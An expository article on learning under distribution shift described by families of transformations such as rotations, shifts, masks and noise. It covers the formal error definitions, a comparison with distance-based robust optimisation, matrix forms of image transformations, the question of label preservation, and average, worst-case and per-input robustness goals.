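# Learning under distribution shift described by families of transformations

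## What it means to describe a shift by transformations

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. The classical guarantees of learning theory assume that training examples and later inputs come from the same distribution, so a predictor that makes few mistakes on a large enough sample will probably make few afterwards. One way to weaken this assumption is to list the transformations that may make later inputs differ from the training data, such as rotating an image by up to 30 degrees, moving it sideways by a few pixels, or adding noise, and to ask for a predictor that works under every transformation on the list.

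Suppose a warehouse trains a classifier on upright photographs of parcels, each labelled "damaged" or "intact". Then a bracket sags, tilting the camera ten degrees. The parcels haven't changed, and a dented one is still dented in a tilted photograph. But the classifier now receives images unlike those it was trained on, and nobody has labelled any photographs from the tilted camera.

Much smaller changes can matter. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved a crop by one pixel inside a slightly larger picture, roughly what a tiny turn of the camera does. In leading models of the time, at least one such move altered the internal representation of about 40% of test images enough to change which of 1,300 pictures of the same class was the closest match. The final label changed less often. DINOv2, one of those models, kept the same label under every one-pixel move for about 93%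 of images. Larger rotations still caused errors two years later. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of rotated photographs as rotations of the original but only 53% of rotated printed letters.

### The basic definitions

*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) provides the framework that makes the parcel case precise (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution"). It begins with a *source distribution* $D$, an unknown distribution over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its label. In the warehouse, $x$ is an upright photograph and $y$ is one of two labels. The learner, which is any procedure that turns examples into a predictor, receives only $m$ pairs drawn independently from $D$.

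A *transformation* $T$ is a fixed map from inputs to inputs, such as "rotate by 10 degrees". The set of maps that the learner must cope with is the *family of transformations*, written $\mathcal{T}$. Each map in it produces a *transformed distribution* $T(D)$: draw a pair $(x, y)$ from $D$, replace $x$ by $T(x)$, and keep $y$. The error of a predictor $h$ on that distribution is

$$\mathrm{err}(h, T(D)) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(T(x)) \neq y\,].$$

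This formula gives the probability that $h$ mislabels the tilted photograph of a parcel drawn from the source distribution $D$. The tilt does not change the parcel's correct label. Only the draw from $D$ is random in this formula.

The learner chooses its predictor from a *hypothesis class* $H$, such as all the functions that one neural network can compute as its weights vary. The simplest method is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which picks the member of $H$ with the fewest errors on the training data. The *sample complexity* is the number of training examples $m(\varepsilon, \delta)$ that suffices for the chosen predictor to have an error within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the class, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the training set.

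Without shift, that number depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the threshold predictor $h_a$ labels a number "+" if it is at least $a$ and "−" otherwise. The class of thresholds can give the single point 3 either label, with $a = 2$ for "+" and $a = 4$ for "−". But it cannot label 3 "+" and 7 "−", because $a$ would have to be at most 3 and also greater than 7. The same problem arises for any two points, so thresholds have VC dimension 1. Intervals, which label everything between two cut-offs "+", have VC dimension 2. Given three points, they cannot label the outer two "+" and the middle one "−".

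A class is learnable from finitely many examples, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite. This is the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971 and Blumer and colleagues in 1989. In the realizable case, where some member of $H$ makes no errors on $D$, the theorem also pins down the sample complexity. Up to constant factors, $m$ lies between

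$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d\,\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

When no member of $H$ need be free of errors, the case is agnostic, and the price in examples is higher.

### One predictor, learned from source examples alone

The aim is a single predictor $\hat h$ with low error on $T(D)$ for every transformation $T$ in the family. "Low" can be defined in more than one way; Montasser and colleagues' main version compares the largest error of $\hat h$ over the family with the smallest worst-case error that any member of $H$ can reach. Requiring a single predictor is a restriction because the predictor receives only the transformed input and isn't told which transformation produced it. If the transformations rotate photographs, for example, a classifier that knew the angle could turn each photograph back before classifying it.

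It may seem odd that anyone could promise something about tilted photographs without having a single one. The reason is the identity

$$\mathrm{err}(h, T(D)) = \mathrm{err}(h \circ T, D),$$

where $h \circ T$ is the predictor that first applies $T$ and then $h$. An error on the target is an error of a slightly different predictor on the source. With thresholds this is easy to check by hand: if $T$ adds 1 to every number, then a threshold at 5 on the shifted numbers gives exactly the labels of a threshold at 4 on the original ones.

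So the learner can generate its own target data. Suppose it has 5,000 labelled upright photographs and needs to estimate the error of a predictor, fixed in advance, at a ten-degree tilt. It rotates all 5,000 in software and counts the predictor's mistakes. If there are 150, the estimated error is 3%. This estimate is as good as one from 5,000 fresh photographs taken with the tilted camera, provided that the software rotation matches the tilt. The learner can reuse the same photographs for a tilt of five degrees, or of ten degrees the other way, instead of collecting a separate sample from each distribution. However, this reasoning assumes that the predictor was fixed in advance. A learner picks its predictor after looking at the data, so it needs the estimates to be accurate for all members of $H$ and all maps in $\mathcal{T}$ simultaneously, which requires more examples.

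The first of the argument's two assumptions is that the learner can compute $T(x)$ from $x$. Shifman and Weiss's one-pixel move does not quite meet this assumption, because a column of pixels leaves the crop on one side and a new column, which is not in the old crop, enters on the other. The move is a map on $x$ only if $x$ is the larger picture from which the crop was taken.

The other assumption is that the transformations preserve the label. This is hardly in doubt for parcels and small tilts, but it can fail for digits. Suppose the source $D$ is half sixes and half nines, in a typeface where each is exactly the other upside down, and let $T$ be a rotation by 180 degrees. $T(D)$ is still well defined, but it attaches the label "6" to a picture of a nine. Whatever a predictor gets right on $D$ it gets wrong on $T(D)$, so its two errors add up to 1 and the larger is at least one half. No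 amount of data helps, because the problem is that the family contains a map it should not.

### Why not use a distance?

The older and more common approach describes a shift by its size. Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the decision with the best expected result under the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set". *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the method at length. In the present notation, it minimises, over $h$, the largest value of $\mathrm{err}(h, Q)$ for $Q$ in the set. Often the set is a ball containing all distributions within some radius of the training data, according to a chosen measure of discrepancy.

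A popular measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q, D) = \sum_z Q(z) \log \frac{Q(z)}{D(z)}.$$

If $Q$ gives positive probability to an example $z$ that $D$ never produces, the ratio $Q(z)/D(z)$ is infinite, and so is the KL divergence. A KL ball of any finite radius therefore contains only reweighted versions of the source. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) describes this limitation as well known. For example, reweighting can make dented parcels more common in the data, but it cannot add tilted photographs if the source has none.

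A ball around the source distribution can be a poor description of the shift caused by even a small transformation. *The MNIST Database* describes a standard collection of handwritten digits, each scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed in a 28-by-28 image with its centre of mass at the middle. Suppose these images are the source, and the target is the same images moved one pixel to the right. Every centre of mass then moves by one pixel. Even if rounding to whole pixels had left some centres up to half a pixel off, the old and new positions could coincide only at the edges of their ranges. The source and target therefore have almost no images in common, although a person would struggle to tell them apart. No KL ball around the source, however large, contains the target. Total variation distance, another common choice, puts the two distributions almost as far apart as possible,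 so a ball large enough to contain the target excludes almost nothing. The single map "move one pixel right" describes the same shift exactly.

The Wasserstein distance does not have this particular defect. It is the least average cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other, given a cost for turning one input into another, so it depends on how close the inputs are. Gao and Kleywegt compare the grey-level histograms of three images: a true image, a copy that has lost some contrast, and a version so dark that few details are visible. Under the KL divergence, the low-contrast copy is closer to the dark image (2.33) than to the true one (5.05), because KL compares the histograms only at the same grey level and does not account for how close one level is to the next. The Wasserstein distance correctly places the copy closer to the true image (30.7) than to the dark one (84.0).

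A Wasserstein ball contains $T(D)$ once its radius reaches the average distance by which $T$ moves an input, but it can also contain shifts that turn inputs into members of another class while keeping their old labels. Suppose the distance between two black-and-white images is the number of pixels in which they differ, and a "1" is drawn as a vertical stroke one pixel wide and twenty tall. Moving the stroke one column to the right changes forty pixels, while adding a ten-pixel bar at the top, which makes it a "7", changes only ten. Any ball around a collection of such ones that is large enough to include the harmless move therefore also includes the distribution in which every "1" has become a "7" and kept its old label. A learner guarding against the whole ball has to guard against that distribution too.

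Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) argue more broadly in *Beyond Discrepancy* that theory based on discrepancies rarely guarantees high accuracy on the target, even though many models seem to handle shifted data quite well. In one of their examples, the source has zero probability on large parts of the region where the target lies, so the problem looks hopeless when analyzed by density ratios. Yet projecting the data onto one of the two axes aligns the source and target, and the source data alone are enough to identify the right axis. They therefore assume that some such projection exists and have the learner find it. This differs from giving the learner a list of maps, but both approaches rely on the idea that two distributions can be far apart and still closely connected.

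Distances are still useful. If the warehouse takes on fragile goods and the share of damaged parcels doubles, a reweighting captures the change perfectly and no transformation can, because $T(D)$ always has the same proportion of each label as $D$. Using a ball also requires no knowledge of what causes the shift, whereas somebody has to write down the family of transformations. Montasser and colleagues point out that the family could in principle be very rich, because a theorem of Brenier shows that, under mild conditions, for any two distributions of inputs in $\mathbb{R}^d$ some map turns one into the other. But the theorem covers only inputs, not labels, so the map might well carry photographs of intact parcels onto photographs of damaged ones.

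### Where the formulation came from

The idea of linking learning problems by maps is about two decades older than the 2024 framework. *Exploiting Task Relatedness for Multiple Task Learning* (Ben-David and Schuller, 2003) and *A Notion of Task Relatedness Yielding Provable Multiple-Task Learning Guarantees* (Ben-David and Borbely, 2008) define the relatedness of tasks through the distributions that generate the examples. They give conditions under which learning tasks jointly needs fewer examples than learning each alone. *A Foliated View of Transfer Learning* (Petangoda, Monk and Deisenroth, 2020) adopts this notion and distinguishes it from distance. It calls tasks "similar" if the distance between them is small and "related" if some map in a chosen set turns one into the other, and tasks can be either one without the other.

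According to Montasser and colleagues, the 2008 analysis required the maps to form a group and required $h \circ T$ to belong to $H$ whenever $h$ does. Rotations of the plane form a group, but masks do not, because a group must contain an inverse for each of its maps and no map can restore pixels that a mask has blanked out. The 2024 framework drops both requirements and aims instead for good performance on every transformed distribution.

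The worst-case form of that goal comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which Kuhn and colleagues trace to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Montasser and colleagues also use the worst case, but take it over a different set.

The idea of an opponent who chooses the alteration comes from research on adversarial robustness, which studies inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes. The opponent in that research usually sees each input before picking the most damaging change to it. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write even this as a map applied to $D$ that sends each example to the worst point in its neighbourhood, but their map depends on the predictor under attack. Montasser and colleagues' opponent is weaker and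 must commit to a map before seeing any test input. Some real attacks work this way, such as a printed patch designed to fool image classifiers wherever it appears, or a fixed string of text that an attacker adds to every prompt.

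## Writing rotations, translations, masks and noise as a family of maps

An opponent who must commit to a map in advance chooses it from a list, and the learner needs the same list to prepare. For images, many of these maps are matrices. A 3×3-pixel image is small enough to show this by hand.

### Maps that are matrices

Number the pixels row by row:

$$\begin{matrix} x_1 & x_2 & x_3\\ x_4 & x_5 & x_6\\ x_7 & x_8 & x_9 \end{matrix}$$

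The picture is a vector $x$ of nine numbers, where each $x_i$ is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A transformation $T$ is *linear* if $T(x) = Ax$ for some 9-by-9 matrix $A$. Every output pixel is then a weighted sum of input pixels, with the same weights for every picture.

A shift by one pixel to the right turns a row $(a, b, c)$ into $(0, a, b)$. The last pixel leaves the frame and a black one enters on the left (programmers call this zero padding). For a single row, the matrix is

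$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the 9-by-9 matrix has three copies of $S$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A mask that blacks out the centre pixel is a diagonal matrix with the entries 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. A mirror image reverses each row. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, write such a reversal as a matrix with ones on the other diagonal. Reversing all nine numbers at once gives a half turn of the picture instead.

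Rotations by other angles are less tidy, because pixels land between grid points. The software works backwards. For each output pixel, it turns the position back by the angle and looks at the four input pixels around the point it reaches. If that point lies a fraction $s$ of the way across the square they form and a fraction $t$ of the way up, bilinear interpolation assigns the brightness

$$(1-s)(1-t)\,p_{00} + s(1-t)\,p_{10} + (1-s)t\,p_{01} + st\,p_{11},$$

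where $p_{00}$ is the lower left pixel of the four, $p_{10}$ the lower right, $p_{01}$ the upper left and $p_{11}$ the upper right. Pixels outside the picture count as 0. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, give the same rule in slightly different coordinates.

Put the centre pixel at $(0,0)$ and rotate the picture 45 degrees anticlockwise. The middle pixel on the right, at $(1,0)$, takes its value from the point $(0.707, -0.707)$, so its new brightness is

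$$0.500\,x_9 + 0.207\,x_6 + 0.207\,x_8 + 0.086\,x_5.$$

The top right corner takes its value from $(1.414, 0)$, which is partly outside the picture, and becomes $0.586\,x_6$. These are two rows of the rotation's matrix. The weights depend on the angle through its sine and cosine, but they don't depend on what the picture shows, and that makes the map linear. (The familiar 2-by-2 rotation matrix is a different object. It acts on positions, while this one acts on brightness values.)

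Blur, the easiest case, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The simplest blur weights a 3×3 neighbourhood equally, so the matrix row that computes the centre pixel has nine entries of 1/9.

### Affine maps, and maps that are neither

Adding a fixed noise vector $v$ to every picture gives $T(x) = x + v$. This map is not linear, since a linear map leaves an all-black picture black and this one turns it into $v$. It is *affine*, meaning that it has the form $Ax + b$. Montasser and colleagues list fixed noise among their linear transformations, which is correct after a small change of notation. Append a constant 1 to every picture, and

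$$\begin{pmatrix} I & v\\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x\\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} x+v\\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Changes of brightness and contrast can take the same form. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adds a constant $b$ to every pixel and multiplies the result by a positive factor $e^k$.

An affine map sends the midpoint of two pictures to the midpoint of their outputs. Clipping and rounding don't always do this, so they are not affine. For example, a camera might add 0.3 to every pixel and set anything above 1 to 1. Brightness 0.5 then becomes 0.8, and 0.9 becomes 1. If the map were affine, the midpoint 0.7 would become 0.9, but it becomes 1.

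Many realistic corruptions fail it too. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set that applies 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths, to photographs from the ImageNet collection. An adapted copy of its code in the Python library yamle shows what several of them do:

| Corruption | Operation before any clipping | Form |
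|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | averages neighbouring pixels | linear |
| Lower contrast | moves each pixel towards the picture's mean | linear |
| Frost | adds a stored picture of frost to a dimmed original | affine for each frost picture |
| Fog | adds a random cloud, then rescales by a factor that depends on the brightest pixel | neither |
| Snow | takes the larger of two brightness values at each pixel, among other steps | neither |
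| JPEG compression | discards detail by rounding | neither |

Clipping does not change blurred or lower-contrast images, because both operations average values already in range. It can change frosted images, because frost can push bright pixels past white. The framework allows all of these maps, since $T(D)$ is defined for every function $T$. Linearity matters for the number of training examples needed, because linear maps do not increase the bound on that number for many classes of predictor.

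### Fixed noise and fresh noise

A damaged sensor may add the same pattern $v$ to every photograph, and that is a single map. In dim light, a sensor adds a new random pattern $V$ each time. This is not a map from inputs to inputs, because the same scene gives a different photograph at every attempt. It is a random choice among maps. Write $T_v(x) = x + v$. If $V$ is independent of the example $(x, y)$, then

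$$\Pr[h(x+V)\neq y] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_V\big[\mathrm{err}(h, T_V(D))\big] \;\le\; \sup_v\, \mathrm{err}(h, T_v(D)).$$

The error under fresh noise is an average over the noise patterns, so it cannot exceed the worst-case error. If three equally likely patterns give errors of 2%, 3% and 10%, the error under fresh noise is 5% and the worst-case error is 10%. A bound on the worst-case error therefore also applies to fresh noise, but a predictor with 5% error under fresh noise may still have a much higher error on one pattern.

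The argument also works for randomness that isn't additive. The spread of the "shot noise" in ImageNet-C depends on how bright each pixel is, so the noise is not independent of the picture. But the program generates the noise from random numbers that are independent of the picture, and with those numbers fixed, the program is an ordinary, nonlinear map. The same is true of fog, where the program generates a different cloud for each picture.

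However, the family must contain every pattern the noise can produce. Gaussian noise can produce any pattern, including one that turns the photograph of an intact parcel into the photograph of a dented one, so no predictor works for all of them. Admitting only patterns up to some size avoids this problem. If $V$ falls outside the admitted set with probability $\eta$, the error under fresh noise is at most the worst-case error over the admitted set plus $\eta$. For the nine-pixel picture, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, 99% of the patterns drawn have length at most 0.47.

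Many experiments use fresh noise. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) applied a random change of appearance plus Gaussian noise to handwritten digits. They tested a method that outputs a set of candidate labels, which they had calibrated on clean digits so that the set would include the right label 80% of the time. The sets included the right label 72% of the time at noise strength 0.7 and 24% of the time at strength 2.0.

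The inequality doesn't cover an opponent who looks at the input before choosing a map. Suppose there are ten pictures and ten maps, and each map causes the predictor to err on exactly one picture, a different one for each map. Every map then has an error of 10%, but an opponent who sees the picture can always pick the map that causes an error on it, which raises the error to 100%. A fixed rule can depend on the input and still belong to the family. For example, a camera that automatically brightens dark scenes follows one rule, which can be included as a single nonlinear map. The opponent's rule can't be included this way because it changes with the predictor.

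### Groups, and families that are not groups

A *group* of maps contains the map that changes nothing, the inverse of each of its maps, and the composition of any two of them. The rotations of the plane through all angles form a group, and so do the rotations of a square picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which only rearrange its pixels. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) use these four rotations as an example in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*. A group divides all possible pictures into *orbits*, which are sets of pictures that the maps turn into one another. On the 3-by-3 grid, a picture with one bright corner has an orbit of four, a picture with a bright middle row has an orbit of two, and a picture with a bright centre is alone in its orbit. Shao and colleagues assume that every picture in an example's orbit has the same correct label.

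Many useful families are not groups. Rotations of up to 30 degrees don't form a group, because two rotations of 20 degrees make one of 40. Crops and masks have no inverse. Applying two blurs in sequence gives another blur, but the family need not contain their inverses, so blurs form only what *Blur Invariants for Image Recognition* (2023) calls a semigroup. Li and colleagues show that the squared radii of Gaussian blurs add, so a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5.

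Shifts of an image behave like a group only while no part of the image moves past the edge. With zero padding, shifting the row $(a, b, c)$ one step right and then one step left gives $(a, b, 0)$, which is the same as masking the last entry.

Rotations on a pixel grid fail for a less obvious reason, which is that the picture has to be resampled. If only the bottom right corner of the 3-by-3 picture is lit, one anticlockwise quarter turn moves the light to the top right corner at full brightness. Two turns of 45 degrees, with interpolation each time, leave a brightness of 0.29 in that corner and 0.10 in each of the two pixels next to it, so about half the light is lost. The damage is much milder in larger pictures, but Fischer and colleagues point out that rotating a picture back by the same angle still doesn't restore it. Data without pixels can avoid this problem. *TPC* (2022) notes that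 in a point cloud, a list of 3D coordinates such as a laser scanner produces, rotations about one fixed axis add up exactly, and that rotations about different axes still combine into rotations, though their angles no longer simply add.

A theorem about groups applies to ideal rotations, but only approximately to the rotations that software performs. Montasser and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring the transformations to form a group.

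Composing maps enlarges the family quickly, since $k$ maps give up to $k^2$ ordered pairs. The order matters. For example, blacking out the centre and then shifting right leaves the black spot on the right, while shifting first leaves it in the centre. In their image experiments, Wu and colleagues chose two different operations at random from a list of sixteen. The fifteen that act on a single picture give 210 ordered pairs, not counting different strengths. A composition of linear maps is still linear, since its matrix is the product of their matrices.

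### When the label does not survive

Composing transformations that each preserve a label can also change the correct label. A "6" turned by 30 degrees is still a "6", but six such turns make it a "9". Repeated paraphrasing can cause a similar problem in text. *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018) compares it to the children's game of telephone, in which a sentence drifts a little further from its original meaning at every step.

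Let $f(x)$ be the correct label of $x$. A map $T$ preserves labels if $f(T(x)) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ that the source can produce. A map can therefore preserve labels for one source but not for another. Wu and colleagues give an example with numerical labels, where $f(x) = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3$ and every source input has the form $(a, b, 0)$. A quarter turn takes this input to $(a, 0, -b)$, and the label is $a - \tfrac12 b$ both before and after. The same turn takes $(0, 0, 1)$, which this source cannot produce, to $(0, 1, 0)$ and changes the label from $\tfrac12$ to $-\tfrac12$.

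Whether a transformation is suitable depends just as much on the task. A left-right reflection turns "b" into "d" and garbles most text. Yet *AlbumentationsX* (2026), which describes a software library for altering training images, notes that the same reflection may be fine for road scenes, because the same objects remain in view. It may not be fine for a classifier that reads the road signs. The library also handles tasks where the label must move with the image. If the label is a box around a pedestrian, shifting the photograph means shifting the box, so the rule "transform $x$ and keep $y$" does not apply directly.

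The strength of a transformation can also determine whether it preserves the label. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) notes that a large enough shift moves the object out of the picture. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) reports that in photographs of house numbers, an "8" shifted halfway out of the frame looks like a "3". The paper therefore drops sideways shifts for that dataset, and it also drops rotations because a rotated "6" can look like a "9".

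The safe range can differ from class to class. In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021), a method that learned a single range of rotations for all digits arrived at about 120 degrees in either direction, far beyond what is safe for a "6". Giving each digit its own range would fix this in training, but the maps in $\mathcal{T}$ do not depend on an input's label. If $\mathcal{T}$ must be safe for every digit, its rotations must therefore stay within the narrowest safe range of any digit.

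Masks destroy information, which can make one class look like another. A mask over a parcel's only dent produces a photograph of an intact-looking parcel with the label "damaged". If 2% of all parcels are damaged only in the corner that the mask covers, a predictor that labels intact-looking parcels "intact" is wrong on those 2%, however much data it has seen. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) argues that the operations people supply will almost never turn a plane into a car, though they may often turn it into an unrecognisable image. This is plausible for planes and cars, but less so for damaged and intact parcels.

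One way to check a family before relying on it is to look for collisions, which are pairs of training examples with different labels that maps in the family turn into the same or nearly the same picture. If the resulting pictures are identical, every predictor gets at least one of them wrong. Another way is to ask people who haven't seen the originals to label transformed pictures. If 300 randomly chosen pictures under one map all keep their labels, then with 95% confidence the map spoils fewer than 1% of pictures. It is sensible to test the strongest maps first, although a stronger map isn't always more harmful, since a half turn can spoil a label but a full turn leaves the picture unchanged. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) uses data on human vision and the accuracy of a stand-in model to estimate how much confidence a label still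 deserves at each strength.

If a predictor labels a picture correctly under every map, the label was recoverable, but a predictor that fails may simply be weak. *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019) reports a small test in which linear classifiers had a 13% error rate on rotated sixes and nines, but linear classifiers are a very limited class. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) found that a half turn lowered a network's consistency on handwritten sixes and nines by only 2–3%, less than expected, and suggests that the network was using features that people find hard to pick up. Handwritten nines are not exact upside-down sixes, so the two digits collide less completely than in a typeface where they are.

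### A running example with 775 maps

The later sections need a family that is concrete and finite. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested image classifiers on a grid of small rotations and shifts. Each map turns the picture by an angle $\theta$ about its centre and then shifts it by $(\delta u, \delta v)$ pixels, so that a point at $(u, v)$ moves to

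$$\begin{pmatrix} u'\\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u\\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u\\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}.$$

The software computes brightness values by bilinear interpolation and fills the empty space with black. For the 28-by-28 digits of MNIST, the grid combines 31 angles, from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 2, with five shifts along each axis (−3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels). This gives $31 \times 5 \times 5 = 775$ maps, including the identity. Each map is a 784-by-784 matrix with at most four nonzero entries per row.

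This family is not a group. A turn of 30 degrees followed by one of 2 degrees adds up to 32 degrees, which is not on the grid. Two shifts in a row can also differ from a single shift by their total distance. A shift of 1.5 pixels makes each new pixel the average of two old ones, so applying it twice blends three old pixels with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, whereas a single shift of 3 pixels copies one old pixel exactly.

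The maps seem to preserve the labels. The limit of 30 degrees keeps sixes well away from nines, and the digits have a margin of several pixels around them. More directly, the best single network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on transformed digits classified 97.9% of the test digits correctly under all 775 maps, so at least that share must stay recognisable throughout the family. Their test is harder than the worst-case error used here because it let the opponent pick a map separately for each picture.

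A real camera can tilt by 7 degrees, which is not on the list. The nearest grid angles are 1 degree away, a difference of about a quarter of a pixel at the edge of a 28-pixel picture. The gaps between shifts are wider, and a true shift can be up to 0.75 pixels from the nearest grid value in each direction. A guarantee for the 775 maps doesn't automatically extend to the maps between them. Gaps of this size may matter, because Shifman and Weiss found that a one-pixel move sometimes changes a model's label.

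## Choosing what the learner should guarantee

In the running example, a predictor has 775 error rates, one for each map. One network may beat another on 700 maps and do badly on the other 75, so the learner needs a rule for comparing them before it can look for the best predictor. Researchers use at least four such rules, which can rank the same two networks differently.

### Averages and worst cases

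The mildest goal is a low average. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over the family, for example one that gives each of the 775 maps the same weight. The average error is

$$A(h) = \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mu}\big[\mathrm{err}(h, T(D))\big].$$

The average error can be low even when the error on one map is very high. If the average is 0.1% over 775 equally weighted maps, a single map could have an error of 77.5%.

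Montasser and colleagues mainly study the worst-case error, which is the error on the worst single map:

$$W(h) = \sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}} \mathrm{err}(h, T(D)).$$

This goal does not require weights. $W(h)$ is also the largest average error that any $\mu$ could produce, since $\mu$ could put all its weight on the worst map.

The strictest goal lets the map depend on the input. An input then counts as a mistake if even one map in the family makes the predictor mislabel it:

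$$P(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,h(T(x)) \neq y \text{ for at least one } T\in\mathcal{T}\,\big].$$

$W$ corresponds to an opponent who must commit to a map in advance, and $P$ to one who sees each input first.

Two inputs and two maps are enough to show how much the order matters. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are equally likely, so are $T_1$ and $T_2$, and the predictor mislabels two of the four possible pictures. The average error is 1/2 whichever two they are, but the other measures depend on where the mistakes fall:

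| Mislabelled pictures | Average $A$ | Worst map $W$ | Worst map for each input $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T_1(a)$ and $T_2(b)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $T_1(a)$ and $T_1(b)$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $T_1(a)$ and $T_2(a)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, each map causes a mistake on a different input. An opponent who must commit to one map causes a mistake on one of the two inputs, while an opponent who sees the input before choosing a map can cause a mistake on both.

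For every predictor $h$, $A(h) \le W(h) \le P(h)$, because an average cannot exceed the largest value it averages, and any input that $h$ gets wrong under the worst map is one it gets wrong under at least one map. A low $P(h)$ is therefore the strongest of the three guarantees. In the other direction, we have only the weak bound $P(h) \le kW(h)$ for $k$ maps. With 775 maps, the per-input error $P(h)$ can be 100% even when the worst-case error $W(h)$ is 0.2%.

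With infinitely many maps, no such bound holds. Suppose the inputs are distributed uniformly around a circle, all with the label "+", and the family contains every rotation. A predictor that outputs "−" at one point and "+" everywhere else has zero error under each rotation, because a random input lands on that point with probability zero. But for every input, some rotation moves it to that point, so $W(h) = 0$ and $P(h) = 1$.

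### Which threats each goal covers

If a worker photographs parcels with a handheld scanner, the angle changes with every picture, so the average error over angles is the warehouse's error rate, provided $\mu$ matches the worker's habits. A sagging bracket stays at one angle for months. A low average over the angles it might have taken can hide a high error at that one angle, so the worst-case error is the relevant number. The worst-case error is also the relevant number for an attacker who relies on a printed patch or a fixed string of text.

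$P$ is the right measure for an attacker who can try different transformations of each input. For example, a dishonest sender might photograph a dented parcel from many angles and submit the picture that the classifier labels "intact".

$P$ also matters when there is no attacker. Badly dented parcels may not lie flat on the belt, so they appear tilted in the images while intact ones appear upright. The tilt then depends on the parcel, and a bound on $W$ does not cover this dependence. In the first row of the table above, if $a$ always arrives under $T_1$ and $b$ always under $T_2$, the predictor is wrong every time, although its worst-case error is 1/2. Someone who notices the dependence can add a map to the family that tilts only the badly dented parcels, but a bound on $P$ covers the dependence even if nobody notices it.

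The milder goals also have advantages. Training for the average is simple, because the learner can add randomly transformed copies to its data and train as usual. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) also proves that the number of examples needed for this goal depends on the VC dimension of $H$ and not on how complicated the family is.

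For $P$, the known guarantees were much weaker until recently. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that a class can have VC dimension 1 and still be unlearnable by any proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of $H$, however many examples it receives. An improper learner, which may output any predictor, could succeed, but the known bounds on its sample size could be exponential in the VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that an improper learner needs no more examples than ordinary learning does, up to a constant factor, whatever the family. The learner trains many predictors, each on a random subset of about half the data, and combines them by vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) independently proved the same result slightly earlier for the realizable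 case.

The learner should not always aim for $P$, because the predictor with the lowest $P$ in the class, which these theorems use as the benchmark, can have a poor $W$. In the earlier example with ten pictures and ten maps, the predictor had a $W$ of 10% and a $P$ of 100%. Suppose another predictor $g$ errs on the same three pictures under all ten maps, so $W(g)$ and $P(g)$ are both 30%. A learner that minimises $P$ picks $g$. If the only danger is a sagging bracket, that choice triples the relevant error, $W$, from 10% to 30%. The conflict disappears when some predictor in $H$ has $P = 0$, since its $W$ is then zero too.

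### The best achievable worst-case error

A learner can't promise a low worst-case error without knowing whether the class contains a predictor that has one. The usual guarantee is therefore relative. The *best achievable worst-case error* is

$$\mathrm{OPT}_\infty = \inf_{h\in H}\,\sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\,\mathrm{err}(h, T(D)),$$

and the learner should return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a predictor $\hat h$ with $W(\hat h) \le \mathrm{OPT}_\infty + \varepsilon$.

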